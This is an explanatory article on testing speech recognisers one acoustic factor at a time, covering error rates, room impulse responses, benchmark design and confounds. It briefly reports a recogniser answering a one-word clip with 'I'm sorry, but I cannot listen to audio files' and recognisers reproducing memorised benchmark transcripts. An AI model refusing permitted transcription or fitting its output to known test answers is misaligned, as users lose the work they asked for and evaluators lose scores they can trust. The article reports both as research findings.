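# Testing speech models one acoustic factor at a time: reverberation, microphone distance and noise gaps

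## Speech recognition errors and the ways sound is degraded

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into written text. Dictation software, captioning services and voice assistants depend on it, and in an assistant the transcript often goes straight to another program that acts on it. On clean recordings made close to the mouth, current systems get roughly 95% of words right. They can do far worse when the room echoes, when the speaker sits across a table or when noise fills the pauses. Everyday recordings tend to have several of these problems at once, so a poor score on one of them does little to show which problem caused the errors.

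Factorised robustness evaluation tries to separate the causes of recognition errors. The tester alters one acoustic property of a set of utterances (short stretches of speech, usually a sentence or so) in known steps and counts the errors at each step. Two benchmarks supply much of the recent evidence. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents WildASR, a four-language test set built from real human speech. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) places newly recorded speech in simulated rooms.

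### Counting errors

The usual score is the word error rate, or WER. It compares the recogniser's output with a reference, a transcript of what the talker actually said. A program finds the smallest number of edits that separates the two texts, where an edit is a substituted word (S), a deleted word (D) or an inserted word (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

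If someone says "turn the lights off now" and the recogniser writes "turn the light off", one word has changed and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%. If the recogniser instead gets all five words right but adds "thank you for watching see you next time", it has made eight insertions and no other errors, so the rate is 8/5, or 160%.

Substitutions and deletions alone cannot push the error rate past 100%, because each uses up one spoken word. A rate above 100% means that the recogniser added words. An empty transcript would score exactly 100%. Saini and colleagues measured worse rates, 117% and 137%, for two of the smallest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, in their noisiest condition with a stationary talker. Both versions stay below 10% on clean speech.

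For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, testers commonly count characters instead of words and report a character error rate (CER). Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a word count would depend on how somebody chose to divide the text. The first faulty transcript above has a WER of 40% but a CER of only 21%, because it lacks just four of the nineteen letters in the reference. An English WER and a Korean CER of the same size therefore do not indicate equally poor recognition, and it is safer to compare languages by how much each rate rose from its value on clean audio.

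Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open ASR Leaderboard* how transcripts are usually prepared for scoring. A script removes capitals, punctuation and fillers such as "um", standardises spelling and writes numbers in one form, so that "zero" and "0" match. The choice of these rules can by itself change how systems rank. Errors are also counted without regard to meaning. One of the errors that Tay and colleagues report turned "no I can" into "no I can't", which counts about as much as a misspelt name.

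The error rate for a test set can change greatly depending on how the errors from its clips are combined. The common practice, set out formally in *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), is to add up the edits over the whole test set and divide by the total number of reference words. This gives the pooled, or corpus-level, rate. The alternative is to compute a rate for each utterance and then look at the mean or spread of those rates. Tay and colleagues list a failure in which the talker says only "Yeah" and the system replies "I'm sorry, but I cannot listen to audio files", followed by another seven words. That is sixteen edits against one spoken word, or 1,600%. If the test set's only other clip is 99 words long and perfectly transcribed, the pooled rate is 16% and the mean of the two utterance rates is 800%. Both figures are correct, but the pooled rate measures errors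 per word spoken, so it can stay modest while a few short clips go very badly wrong.

### How recognisers turn sound into text

A recogniser first cuts the audio into short overlapping windows, or frames. For far-field speech, which is recorded at a distance, *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, 2020) gives typical window lengths of 25 to 128 milliseconds, with a new window starting every 10 to 32 milliseconds. A neural network called the encoder converts the frames into a sequence of numerical descriptions, and a decoder turns this sequence into text. The families of recogniser differ mainly in the decoder.

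Models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) stay closest to the audio. For each frame, the model predicts either an output symbol or a separator, written here as an underscore. A fixed rule then merges repeated symbols and drops the separators, so "h h e l l _ l o o" becomes "hello". Training adds up the probabilities of all the frame sequences that collapse to the correct text, so no one has to mark where each sound begins. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) explains that CTC amounts to an acoustic-only model, while the transducer, which extends it, has a second network that acts as a language model. The transducer's score for each symbol therefore depends on both the position in the audio and the text so far. Both kinds of model move through the recording in order and finish when the frames run out. They can write nonsense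 over a stretch of noise, but the length of the recording limits how much.

Encoder-decoder models, of which Whisper is the best known, generate the transcript one piece at a time. At each step the decoder uses the encoded audio and everything it has already written, and it stops when it produces an end marker. Speech language models work the same way, but their decoder is a large language model already trained on a lot of text, which can write without any audio. Neither design ties the length of the output to the length of the audio, and there is always a most probable next word, even when the audio carries little information. Tay and colleagues cut one recording off after "so Putin took the", and a system completed the sentence with sixteen more words about Putin taking the measure of the West, an error rate of 400%. Fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the audio is usually called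 hallucination.

Text-generating designs are more accurate on ordinary test sets, which helps explain why developers keep building them. Srivastav and colleagues run the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers. As of March 2026, the best transducer ranked tenth in English and the best CTC model thirty-fourth, behind models with encoder-decoder or language-model decoders. The frame-by-frame designs are faster, though. That transducer transcribed audio at 3,390 times real time, compared with 525 for the top-ranked model.

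In 2024 tests by Shah and colleagues, on models that are now of historical interest, transducers held up best under ordinary corruptions such as noise and echo, but CTC models did worse than encoder-decoder models. Frame-by-frame models are therefore not necessarily more robust. Tying the output to audio frames limits how much text a model can add, but it does little to help the model recognize a consonant that reverberation has badly blurred.

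### What a room does to a signal

Most controlled tests rest on one equation. Let s be the speech as it leaves the talker, h the room impulse response and n the noise at the microphone. The recorded signal y is then

y = h ∗ s + n

The room impulse response, or RIR, is the sound that a microphone records when a single click is made elsewhere in the room. It begins with the click itself, arriving by the straight path, and continues with a train of weaker copies that have bounced off walls, ceiling and furniture. One can treat speech as a dense run of clicks of different heights. Each of them sets off its own scaled copy of the RIR, and the copies pile up. The asterisk stands for this operation, convolution. Written out for a digital recording it reads

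y[t] = h[0]·s[t] + h[1]·s[t−1] + h[2]·s[t−2] + … + n[t]

In a simple example of reverberation, the speech consists of two samples, 1 and 0.5, and the room adds one echo two samples later at 0.6 times the original amplitude. The microphone receives 1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, so the sound lasts twice as long, and its second half is an echo of the first. In real speech, the echo of one syllable overlaps the next.

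Using the equation, a tester can record clean speech once, convolve it with any number of measured or simulated RIRs, add noise at a chosen strength and know exactly what has changed. The equation assumes that h stays fixed during an utterance, although a moving talker or even a change in room temperature alters it. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues defend this idealisation, arguing that an utterance lasts only a few seconds. The equation does not cover some kinds of damage. An overloaded microphone flattens the peaks of the waveform, a telephone codec discards part of the signal, and noise inserted between phrases lengthens the recording without covering any speech.

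A room impulse response (RIR) has three parts: the direct sound, the early reflections and, after about 50 milliseconds, a dense tail of late reverberation. The early reflections help both human listeners and recognisers because they arrive soon enough to reinforce the direct sound, but the late reverberation makes speech harder to recognise. According to Haeb-Umbach and colleagues, the response takes 0.3 to 0.7 seconds to die away in a typical living room. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, a half-second decay spreads each sound over about fifty frames.

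Three numbers summarise an RIR, and later sections rely on all of them. The reverberation time, RT60, is the time that sound takes to decay by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its energy, after the source stops. Because background noise usually hides the end of a real decay, engineers often fit a shorter stretch and extrapolate; the T20 that Saini and colleagues report is an estimate of this sort, from 20 decibels of decay. The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) and the early-to-late energy ratio (C50) both compare energies, which one obtains by squaring the samples of h and adding them up over the relevant stretch:

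DRR = 10 log₁₀ (energy of the direct sound / energy of all reflections)

C50 = 10 log₁₀ (energy in the first 50 ms / energy after 50 ms)

The 50 ms window for C50 starts when the direct sound arrives. Suppose the direct sound carries 4 units of energy, the early reflections 4 and the late tail 2. The DRR is 10 log₁₀ (4/6), or −1.8 dB, and the C50 is 10 log₁₀ (8/2), or +6 dB. The same recording is dominated by reflections as measured by DRR but fairly clear as measured by C50, because C50 groups the early reflections with the direct sound and DRR groups them with the late tail. In the simulated rooms of Saini and colleagues, C50 ranged from −7.8 to 19.6 dB, with a mean of 5.3 dB. RT60 depends mostly on the room, while DRR and C50 also change when the talker steps back from the microphone.

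Noise has its own ratio. The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the energy of the speech as it reaches the microphone with the energy of the noise there:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (energy of h ∗ s / energy of n)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB, the speech has a hundred times the energy of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and below zero the noise is stronger. An SNR is hard to interpret without knowing where the tester measured it and over which parts of the recording. Saini and colleagues measure it at the simulated microphone, because reverberation builds up differently from room to room and a ratio set at the source poorly predicts the one at the microphone. They also count only the moments when the talker is speaking. If a clip is half pauses and has steady noise throughout, counting the pauses doubles the noise energy and leaves the speech energy almost unchanged, which lowers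 the measured SNR by 3 dB. The "10 dB" conditions in two benchmarks can therefore be rather different.

### From Aurora to the leaderboards

Speech researchers have long tested recognisers on recordings degraded in controlled ways. In 2000 Hans-Günter Hirsch and David Pearce published the Aurora task, which added noise to clean recordings of spoken digits at fixed signal-to-noise ratios, so anyone could plot errors against noise level and compare systems on the same recordings. The vocabulary was tiny, though, and Shah and colleagues consider the multi-corruption benchmarks of those years too simple for modern recognisers.

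Later challenges moved towards real rooms and harder speech. Their error rates are now out of date, but they show how much distance used to matter. In the REVERB challenge, whose baseline dates from 2014, people read newspaper sentences two to three metres from the microphones. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues report that the baseline recogniser had an error rate of 49% with a single microphone, that a stronger acoustic model reduced this to 22.2%, and that several microphones with signal processing to remove the reverberation reduced it to 6.14%. The third round of the CHiME series used sentences read into a tablet computer on buses, in cafés and on streets, where the best systems cut the error rate from 33% to 2.7%. The fifth round recorded four-person dinner parties in 20 homes, where the baseline's error rate was nearly 80%. In the sixth round, in 2020, the best result was still 30.5%.

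These sets tested whole systems under realistic conditions, but they made it hard to tell why a system failed. In a single dinner party recording, people interrupt each other, speak casually and sit at varying distances from the microphone. The ASpIRE challenge, which used conversational speech recorded from a distance, showed a related problem. Its development recordings varied more in their microphones, while its final test recordings varied more in their rooms. In *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset*, Szöke, Skácel and colleagues (2018) conclude from the challenge that steady progress on one test set may not carry over to related recordings made under new conditions.

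Model selection has come to rely on leaderboards that average over many test sets. For short English clips, the Open ASR Leaderboard ranks each system by the average of its error rates on separate sets of audiobooks, TED talks, parliamentary speeches, podcasts, earnings calls and meetings, mostly recorded close to the talker. The leading systems now have similar scores, and in March 2026 the top ten had average error rates between 5.42% and 6.05%. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined a snapshot from October 2025, in which 0.11 percentage points separated first place from second. Of the 190 possible pairs among the top twenty systems, only 8.95%, about seventeen, differed significantly on a standard paired test. This is partly because the test was weak, with only eight data sets, so the other pairs are not necessarily equal, but the ranking cannot distinguish them.

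More data sets of the same type would make the ranking more precise but would not explain it. Shah and colleagues accept that natural recordings may accurately reflect average real-world performance, but object that nobody controls, or even fully knows, which difficulties each recording contains. Their example is Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection that mixes cheap microphones, background noise and non-native pronunciation. A model that does badly on it may be weak on any of these.

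## What it means to change one factor at a time

To find out which difficulty in a mixed collection like Common Voice lowers a recogniser's accuracy, a tester needs recordings that differ in a single known respect. Testers usually make these by processing copies of clean utterances.

A factor, or axis, is one property of the recording that the tester changes on purpose, such as reverberation time. A severity level is one setting of a factor, such as a reverberation time of 0.8 seconds. A condition is the test set processed at one severity level of one factor. If the tester processes 500 utterances at reverberation times of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds, the test has one factor, three severity levels and three conditions of 500 clips each. The tester computes a separate error rate for each condition.

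A test has a paired design if every degraded clip has a clean twin with the same words and the same talker. The recogniser transcribes both, and the tester scores both transcripts against the same reference. Let N be the number of words in an utterance, e₀ the number of edits on its clean copy and e_L the number on its copy at severity level L. Summed over all utterances, the degradation is

Degradation = Σ (e_L − e₀) / Σ N

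Errors that the recogniser makes on both copies of a sentence cancel out. Suppose it always misspells a surname in the sentence and makes two more mistakes on the echoing copy. The clean copy then has one edit and the echoing copy has three, so the sentence adds only the two extra edits to the sum.

The levels of one factor can usually be ordered by severity, but there is no common scale across factors. Nobody can say whether a reverberation time of 0.8 seconds is more severe than a distance of 8 metres. A finding that one factor harms performance more than another therefore holds only for the levels the tester chose.

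### Changing recordings and sorting them

Processing the audio is an intervention. The alternative is slicing, in which the tester leaves the recordings unchanged, groups them by a measured property such as noise level, speaking rate or length, and compares the groups' error rates. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (Basu, K J and colleagues, 2026) used both methods for Indian languages, so it shows what each can establish.

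Basu and colleagues ran seven recognisers on test sets in Hindi, Bengali, Kannada, Telugu and Marathi, and sorted the utterances by average word length, speaking rate and duration. Error rates were higher for very short utterances and long words. In Hindi the error rate fell as people spoke faster, while in other languages fast speech had higher error rates. The researchers suggest that slow Hindi speech scored badly "possibly due to hesitations or noise". If that is right, hesitation or noise caused the errors, and the recordings affected by them happened to be slow. Their measure of speaking rate makes this more likely, because it divides the number of words by the length of the whole clip, so someone who says six quick words and then fumbles with the phone for five seconds counts as a slow talker.

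Any property correlated with the one used for sorting can produce a gap in this way. In the English part of WildASR, the average error rate is 4.1% for clean read sentences and 19.9% for clean conversational clips. Suppose a tester sorts such a collection by background noise, and noise has no effect on the recogniser. If read speech supplies 80% of the words in the quiet group and 20% in the noisy group, with conversation supplying the rest, the error rate would be 7.3% for the quiet group and 16.7% for the noisy group. That gap would come entirely from the difference between reading and conversation.

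Slicing therefore supports the claim that recordings with a certain property tend to have more errors, which can help a company decide which calls to send to a human transcriber. It does not support the claim that changing the property would change the number of errors. A paired intervention supports a narrow causal claim, that a specific change, made in a specific way and at a specific level, caused a certain number of extra errors by this recogniser on these utterances.

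For Hindi, Basu and colleagues also changed the audio itself, and one of their comparisons separates two causes that normally occur together. An old GSM mobile call loses the high frequencies, because the signal has only 8,000 samples a second, and it is also damaged by the codec, the program that compresses the speech for transmission. One set of copies went through the whole GSM process, and another went through a filter that removed the high frequencies without compression. Results were consistently worse on the GSM copies, while those on the filtered copies stayed close to the results on the original audio. This points to compression as the cause, since both sets lost the high frequencies and only the compressed set gave clearly worse results, although Basu and colleagues conclude that limited bandwidth is the most critical audio factor.

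Some properties of speech can't be changed by an intervention. For example, nobody can re-record an adult as a five-year-old. Of the three parts of WildASR, only the one on recording conditions contains processed copies. The part on children, older adults and accents is a set of slices, so its results need the same caution as Basu's speaking rates. All seven recognisers that Tay and colleagues tested had lower error rates on English speakers aged fifty and over (0.2% to 2.9%) than on clean read English (2.8% to 6.0%). These results don't show that age makes speech easier to recognise, because the older speakers come from another collection, with its own sentences and recording conditions.

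Comparing groups can also miss a real effect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examines models that estimate from a person's speech whether they have Alzheimer's disease. Developers often check that recordings of the diagnostic groups do not differ significantly in noise or reverberation, and take this as a sign that the model's predictions are robust. In the paper, the groups' signal-to-noise ratios did not differ significantly, yet changing the noise in the recordings changed the predictions. When noise is equal across groups, the model cannot use it to distinguish them, but noise can still affect its predictions, for example in a clinic with a louder waiting room.

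### How WildASR makes its degraded clips

Tay and colleagues avoid synthetic voices in WildASR because, in their view, these lack the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real speech. The read sentences come from FLEURS, a public multilingual test set, and the spontaneous conversation comes from collections published by the company MagicData. Both sources cover English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

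Tay and colleagues first discarded recordings that were unintelligible, corrupted or had a poor signal-to-noise ratio. They converted the rest to a single channel at 16,000 samples a second and brought them all to the same loudness. The set then had 947 utterances in English, 1,245 in Chinese, 950 in Japanese and 682 in Korean. They made one processed copy of each utterance for every setting of five factors, and finally checked the transcripts by hand.

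| Factor | Settings | Copies of each utterance | English clips | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | RT60 of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 s | 3 | 2,841 | 10.0 s |
| Distance from microphone | 4, 8 or 16 m | 3 | 2,841 | 10.0 s |
| Phone codec | GSM or G.711 | 2 | 1,894 | 7.5 s |
| Noise gap | 3 or 5 gaps of 0.2 or 0.4 s | 4 | 3,788 | 8.6 s |
| Clipping | loudest 40% of amplitude values flattened | 1 | 947 | 7.5 s |

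Each clip count is the 947 utterances multiplied by the number of settings, so three reverberation times give 2,841 clips and all thirteen settings give 12,311 degraded English clips. The clips repeat the same 947 utterances, and a model that gets a sentence wrong in a mildly echoing room will usually get it wrong in a strongly echoing one too. The 2,841 clips therefore give less information about speech in general than 2,841 separate sentences would.

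A program simulates the room to vary reverberation and distance. To change the distance, it moves the talker and keeps the room's reverberation time fixed. G.711, one of the two codecs, is the standard for landline and internet telephony. Both codecs reduce the audio to 8,000 samples a second, and a final step brings it back to 16,000. The noise in the gaps is steady and artificial. Clipping imitates an overloaded microphone.

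Some of these settings are not strictly severity levels. GSM and G.711 are two kinds of damage with no natural order between them. The copies with three long noise gaps (1.2 seconds of noise) differ from those with five short ones (1.0 second) in both the number and the length of the gaps.

Boson AI, where Tay and most of the team work, released only English clips from *WildASR* (2026), for licensing reasons. The release has 10,058 clips, including 1,000 of accented speech. The other 9,058 are 647 utterances in fourteen versions each, one clean and thirteen degraded. The file names refer to FLEURS, so the 647 seem to be read sentences, and the other 300 of the 947 English utterances, which are missing from the release, seem to be conversational.

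Tay and colleagues describe all five changes as transcript-preserving, meaning that the reference transcript of the clean clip remains correct for the degraded one. A change can fail this test by removing words or making them unintelligible. To check the second possibility, they had people transcribe samples from the benchmark, and the average error rate was 4.7%. That figure covers the whole benchmark, including children's speech and cut-off sentences, so people might also be unable to make out the words in the harshest room or under the heaviest clipping.

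Other tests remove words deliberately. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) applies noise, reverberation, inserted silence and masking, each at three levels, to two data sets, for a total of 216 runs across nine recognisers. Masking replaces 10%, 20% or 30% of the audio with silence, to see how far decoders fall back on what they have learned from text. Some words in the reference transcript are then missing from the audio. A recogniser that leaves them out makes a deletion error for each, while one that guesses them correctly makes no error. A rise in the error rate under masking therefore means something different from a rise under reverberation, where a good enough recogniser could still get every word right.

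### Covering more kinds of damage

Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025, covers much more than WildASR's five factors. It has 114 perturbations and sorts its scenarios into six categories: clean speech, social gatherings, speech variations, environmental effects, digital augmentations and adversarial attacks (noise computed to make a recogniser fail). The environmental category adds recorded noise to clean speech at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, as well as echoes and measured and simulated room responses. The digital category includes changes of pitch and tempo and effects such as chorus.

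The sources of variation in each utterance should be "limited and known". This is easy to achieve with processed copies of clean speech, and each copy can be compared with its clean original, as in WildASR. It is harder with real recordings, which Shah and colleagues also use in their benchmark. They take accented speech from Common Voice, a collection they criticise for its uncontrolled difficulties, and try to limit the difficulties other than accent by keeping only clips with an accent label and a high score from a program that estimates sound quality. This removes the worst recordings, but the accented speakers still say different things from the speakers in the clean recordings.

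The dinner party and meeting recordings have no clean version of the same speech, so Shah and colleagues compute the degradation by subtracting the error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, or, for Spanish, on its multilingual counterpart. Dinner parties differ from audiobooks in microphone distance, but also in interruptions, slang, background music and vocabulary. The result is a fair summary of how much harder dinner parties are than audiobooks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distance. For these scenarios, the benchmark therefore has much the same limits as the natural collections it was meant to improve on.

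### What else changes with the factor

Even in a properly paired test, processing the audio can alter more than the tester intended. In WildASR, for example, the English clips processed with a phone codec or clipping average 7.5 seconds, and neither kind of processing should change a clip's length. The copies with noise gaps average 8.6 seconds, about as expected, because the four settings insert an average of 1.2 seconds of noise. But the copies in simulated rooms average 10.0 seconds, which is 2.5 seconds longer than the codec and clipping copies. The difference is the same in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, to within a tenth of a second.

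Tay and colleagues do not explain the extra time. It most likely comes from the convolution, which lengthens a recording by about the length of the room impulse response. Impulse responses of about 2.5 seconds would produce the observed lengths, but so would a fixed amount of padding. In either case, most of the added time must be nearly silent, because the three reverberation times average only 0.9 seconds.

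The copies meant to test echo and distance therefore contain about twice as much added time without speech as the copies meant to test that factor. Long stretches without speech often occur with hallucinations, which is why Tay and colleagues include noise gaps, so some of the errors they attribute to reverberation may come from the added tail. The effect may be small for Whisper, which pads every short clip with silence to 30 seconds.

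The tail probably affects the conversational clips most, because they are short. Boson AI puts the published data at about 30 hours. After allowing for the accented clips and the time added by processing, that is roughly ten seconds for each clean FLEURS sentence. Since all 947 utterances average 7.5 seconds, the 300 conversational ones must average only about two. An extra 2.5 seconds makes a ten-second sentence a quarter longer but more than doubles the length of a two-second reply. Tay and colleagues found that degradation was often larger on conversational speech and suggest that its greater variability is the reason. The shorter clips could also explain it, and because the two sources differ in both length and variability, comparing them cannot show which is responsible. A direct test would be to trim the tails, or add equally long silence to the clean versions, and see whether the gap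 shrinks.

The other common side effect is a change in loudness. WildASR equalises loudness before it applies the five changes, and Tay and colleagues mention restoring it afterwards only for clipping. In a physical room, direct sound loses 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so moving the talker from 4 to 16 metres weakens it by 12 dB. If the simulated clips keep this difference, those at 16 metres are quieter as well as having more relative reverberation. A recogniser that does not rescale its input could fail on them just because they are quieter.

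Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) control both side effects in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, a study with a different purpose. They add noise to public test recordings or convolve them with measured room responses, then cut every clip to exactly its original length and scale it to its original overall energy. The cutting removes the echo of the last word after the clip's original end, but leaves the echoes that fall on other words, which account for most of reverberation's effect.

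Restoring the energy is less neutral than it looks. Adding noise raises the energy of the clip, so scaling the whole mixture back down makes the speech in it quieter, by

10 log₁₀ (1 + 10^(−SNR/10)) dB

Changing one factor at a time means changing one factor deliberately and knowing what else changes with it. A tester cannot change the signal-to-noise ratio while holding the levels of the speech, the noise and the mixture all fixed, and so has to choose which to let change. If the tester keeps the mixture at the original level of the speech, the speech loses only 0.4 dB at the 10 dB ratio that Lebryk and colleagues report, but 3 dB at a ratio of 0 dB. If the tester leaves the speech untouched, the clip becomes louder overall by the same amounts. Similarly, inserting a noise gap either lengthens the clip or covers some speech.

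### Test sets that the recogniser has already learned

Lebryk and colleagues controlled length and energy to study a problem that signal processing cannot remove. Public test sets have public transcripts, and developers can tune recognisers, deliberately or not, to reproduce them.

Lebryk and colleagues take their main evidence from VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament whose reference transcripts contain many mistakes, such as regularly omitting the "thank you, Mr President" with which speakers begin. To find the mistakes, they had four recognisers transcribe the English test clips and flagged every place where all four differed from the reference. They flagged 1,113 errors in 745 clips, and 93% of these also appeared in a separate human correction of part of the set. A recogniser that follows the audio should differ from the reference in these places. But the six systems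 with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the flagged mistakes, while systems with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

They also silenced spoken numbers and checked whether recognisers wrote them down anyway. On LibriSpeech, the most affected systems produced the exact missing number in about 40% of cases. The systems could have predicted some of these from the surrounding words, but several assigned lower probability to the silenced numbers when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentence. This suggests that something in the sound of the benchmark recordings triggers a learned tendency to match their transcripts.

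The effects of noise and reverberation varied by system. With noise at 10 dB, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen went from reproducing 22% of the flagged mistakes to 3%, and two other recognisers also fell sharply. Cohere's recogniser stayed at 29% with noise and 26% with reverberation. IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi-4 also kept reproducing the mistakes in both conditions.

If a recogniser still reproduces the reference's mistakes on degraded audio, its scores will be flattering on both the clean and degraded copies, so a new benchmark made by processing old test recordings has the same problem as the old one. If it stops reproducing them, the paired comparison is distorted. Canary-Qwen's clean score benefits from mistakes it shares with the reference, and its noisy score mostly does not. The flagged mistakes affect roughly 3% of the reference words, so losing 19 points of agreement on them would add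 about 0.6 points to the word error rate. The degradation formula would count this as damage from noise, although the recogniser has become more faithful to what people said. The 0.6 points are negligible next to the jumps of tens of points that severe conditions cause, but noise at 10 dB raises these recognisers' error rates only a little overall, and 0.6 points is as large as the whole gap between first and tenth place on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026.

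The warning applies most directly to Speech Robust Bench, because LibriSpeech is one of the sets it processes. WildASR takes its read sentences from the public FLEURS test set, which Lebryk and colleagues did not examine, so familiarity is a plausible risk there, but without direct evidence. Lebryk and colleagues recommend test sets that stay private or at least use speakers or dates that the training data cannot include. Saini and colleagues never distribute the test audio for their far-field benchmark. They recorded fifteen people reading 80 English sentences each in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb all reflections. All fifteen appear in every condition, so a difference between conditions cannot come from a change of voices. The drawback is a narrow sample of people and of read English.

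### Settings outside the audio

Speech language models take a written instruction along with the audio, so its wording is another factor that can differ between runs. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded versions of the same request to transcribe and nothing more. In English, the error rates on accented, child and older speech barely moved, with a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points. In Chinese, the standard deviation was 8.3 points for older speakers, 13.7 for accents and 46.1 for children. A tester who rephrased the instruction between the clean and the degraded run could easily mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the room. Keeping the wording fixed prevents this, but the result then holds for that wording, and a system that copes well with echo under one instruction may cope badly under another.

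WildASR uses one default instruction for its main results. Its temperature of 0.2 lets the decoder choose words with a little randomness, so two runs on the same clip can give different transcripts. The transcripts of a clean clip and its degraded version may therefore differ even if the degradation has no effect. Averaging over many clips makes this randomness harmless in a pooled score, but it matters more for claims about single utterances. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* uses the same decoding settings for the clean run and every degraded run, which is the simplest way to keep the settings from causing a systematic difference.

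Tests that ask questions about a recording have another problem, because a model may answer correctly without using the audio. *EchoDistill* (2026) keeps the prompt, answer choices and decoding procedure fixed and replaces the audio with an unrelated recording or silence. If the answers stay correct, matching answers on the clean and noisy versions are not evidence of robustness. The same control would help with transcription of familiar test sets, where silencing a spoken number in the recording has already shown that some of the transcribed text does not come from the audio.

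The scoring script needs the same care. The failures that Tay and colleagues list include transcripts with tags such as "[noise]" or "[sigh]" in place of words. Many scripts delete text in square brackets before counting errors, so an inserted tag isn't counted and a tag that replaces a word is counted as a deletion instead of a substitution. Recognisers are more likely to write such tags for damaged audio than for clean audio, so the choice to delete or keep them can change the measured degradation even when the script treats every clip alike.

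Before attributing a rise in errors to the factor, a tester can go through these points:

- The degraded clip contains every word of the clean one, and people can still make the words out.
- The same talkers appear in every condition.
- The clips have equal loudness, and the tester states whether this refers to the speech or to the whole mixture.
- The clips have equal duration, unless added time is the factor. In that case the tester reports how much time the processing adds to clips of different lengths.
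- Conditions that share a noise type also share the same random draw of noise, as in the benchmark of Saini and colleagues, so that a burst does not cover a name in one condition and a pause in another.
- One text normalisation script scores all transcripts, and somebody has looked at what it does to tags and empty outputs.
- The prompt is identical, and at least one other wording gives a similar result.
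- Decoding settings are identical, with randomness off or with several runs per clip.

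## Reverberation and distance from the microphone

WildASR has two tests of how a room affects speech. The reverberation test varies the reverberation time (RT60) from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, and the far-field test varies the talker's distance from the microphone from 4 to 16 metres at a fixed RT60. Tay and colleagues present these as separate factors, although both act on speech through the same reflections. How separate they are depends on what reflections do to speech and how a simulated room produces them.

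### How reflections cover consonants

In an echoing room, each frame that a recogniser analyses also contains sound left over from earlier frames. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues express this, to a good approximation and separately for each frequency band, as

Y[t] = A[0]·S[t] + A[1]·S[t−1] + A[2]·S[t−2] + … + N[t]

Here S[t] is the clean speech in frame t, N[t] is the noise, and A[k] describes how much of a sound still reaches the microphone k frames after the talker produced it. When the microphone is close to the mouth, only A[0] matters, so each frame contains just its own speech. Across a room the later terms matter too, and a frame with a consonant also contains sound from the preceding vowel.

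In a room with an RT60 of 0.8 seconds, reverberation fades by 75 dB a second. When someone says "eat" there, the tongue blocks the airflow for perhaps 80 milliseconds before the burst of the "t", and the vowel's reverberation fades by only 6 dB in that time. If the burst is 15 dB weaker than the vowel, and the reflected vowel started out as strong as the direct one, the reverberation is still 9 dB stronger than the burst when the burst arrives. It would be 3 dB stronger at an RT60 of 0.4 seconds and 12 dB stronger at 1.6 seconds. The reverberation also fills the short silence before the burst, and that silence helps to identify a "t".

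This example is somewhat harsh, because most of a vowel's energy lies at lower frequencies than the burst of a "t", and a recogniser can tell the bands apart. An "m" or a "b" is easier to mask, since its energy lies in the same bands as the vowel's. Unlike the steady hum of a fan, reverberation consists of speech, so it rises and falls with the words and has much the same spectrum.

Haeb-Umbach and colleagues point out that in a real room, the voice also gets weaker with distance, which often lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and that a distant microphone is likely to pick up a television or the ventilation as well. WildASR's far-field clips have no added noise, so they test the effect of reflections as the talker moves away. That is only part of what happens when someone calls out to a smart speaker from the far end of a kitchen.

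### Building a room from mirror images

Tay and colleagues simulate their rooms with the image-source method, which computes a room impulse response (RIR) from the geometry of the room. A sound that bounces once off a flat wall reaches the microphone as if it came from a second talker behind the wall, at the position of the first talker's mirror image. The program can therefore replace the wall with the image.

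Take a room 6 metres long, 5 metres wide and 3 metres high, with the talker and the microphone 3 metres apart along its length, both at a height of 1.5 metres. The talker stands 1 metre from the wall behind. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It mirrors the talker in the four walls, the floor and the ceiling, which gives six images. The image below the floor is 4.2 metres from the microphone, and the one behind the talker's wall is 5 metres away.
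2. It mirrors the images again, and then the images of the images, to account for sound that bounces twice, three times and so on. The result is a regular grid of images extending in all directions.
3. It divides each image's distance by the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second, to find when its copy of the sound arrives. The direct sound takes 8.7 milliseconds, the floor reflection 12.4 and the reflection from the wall behind the talker 14.6.
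4. It works out how strong each copy is. Amplitude falls in proportion to distance, and each bounce removes a further share. If the surfaces return 93% of the amplitude, the floor reflection arrives at 0.66 times the amplitude of the direct sound and the one from the wall at 0.56 times.
5. It adds all the copies to one list of samples, each at its own time and strength. This list is the RIR.

The number of images grows quickly with delay. In this room, about 235 copies of a click arrive within 50 milliseconds of the click and about 235,000 within half a second, so the late part of an RIR resembles a dense, fading hiss.

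The tester usually wants a certain RT60 and has to find the wall material that produces it. For this there is a formula that the physicist Wallace Sabine found by experiment more than a century ago:

RT60 = 0.161 · V / A

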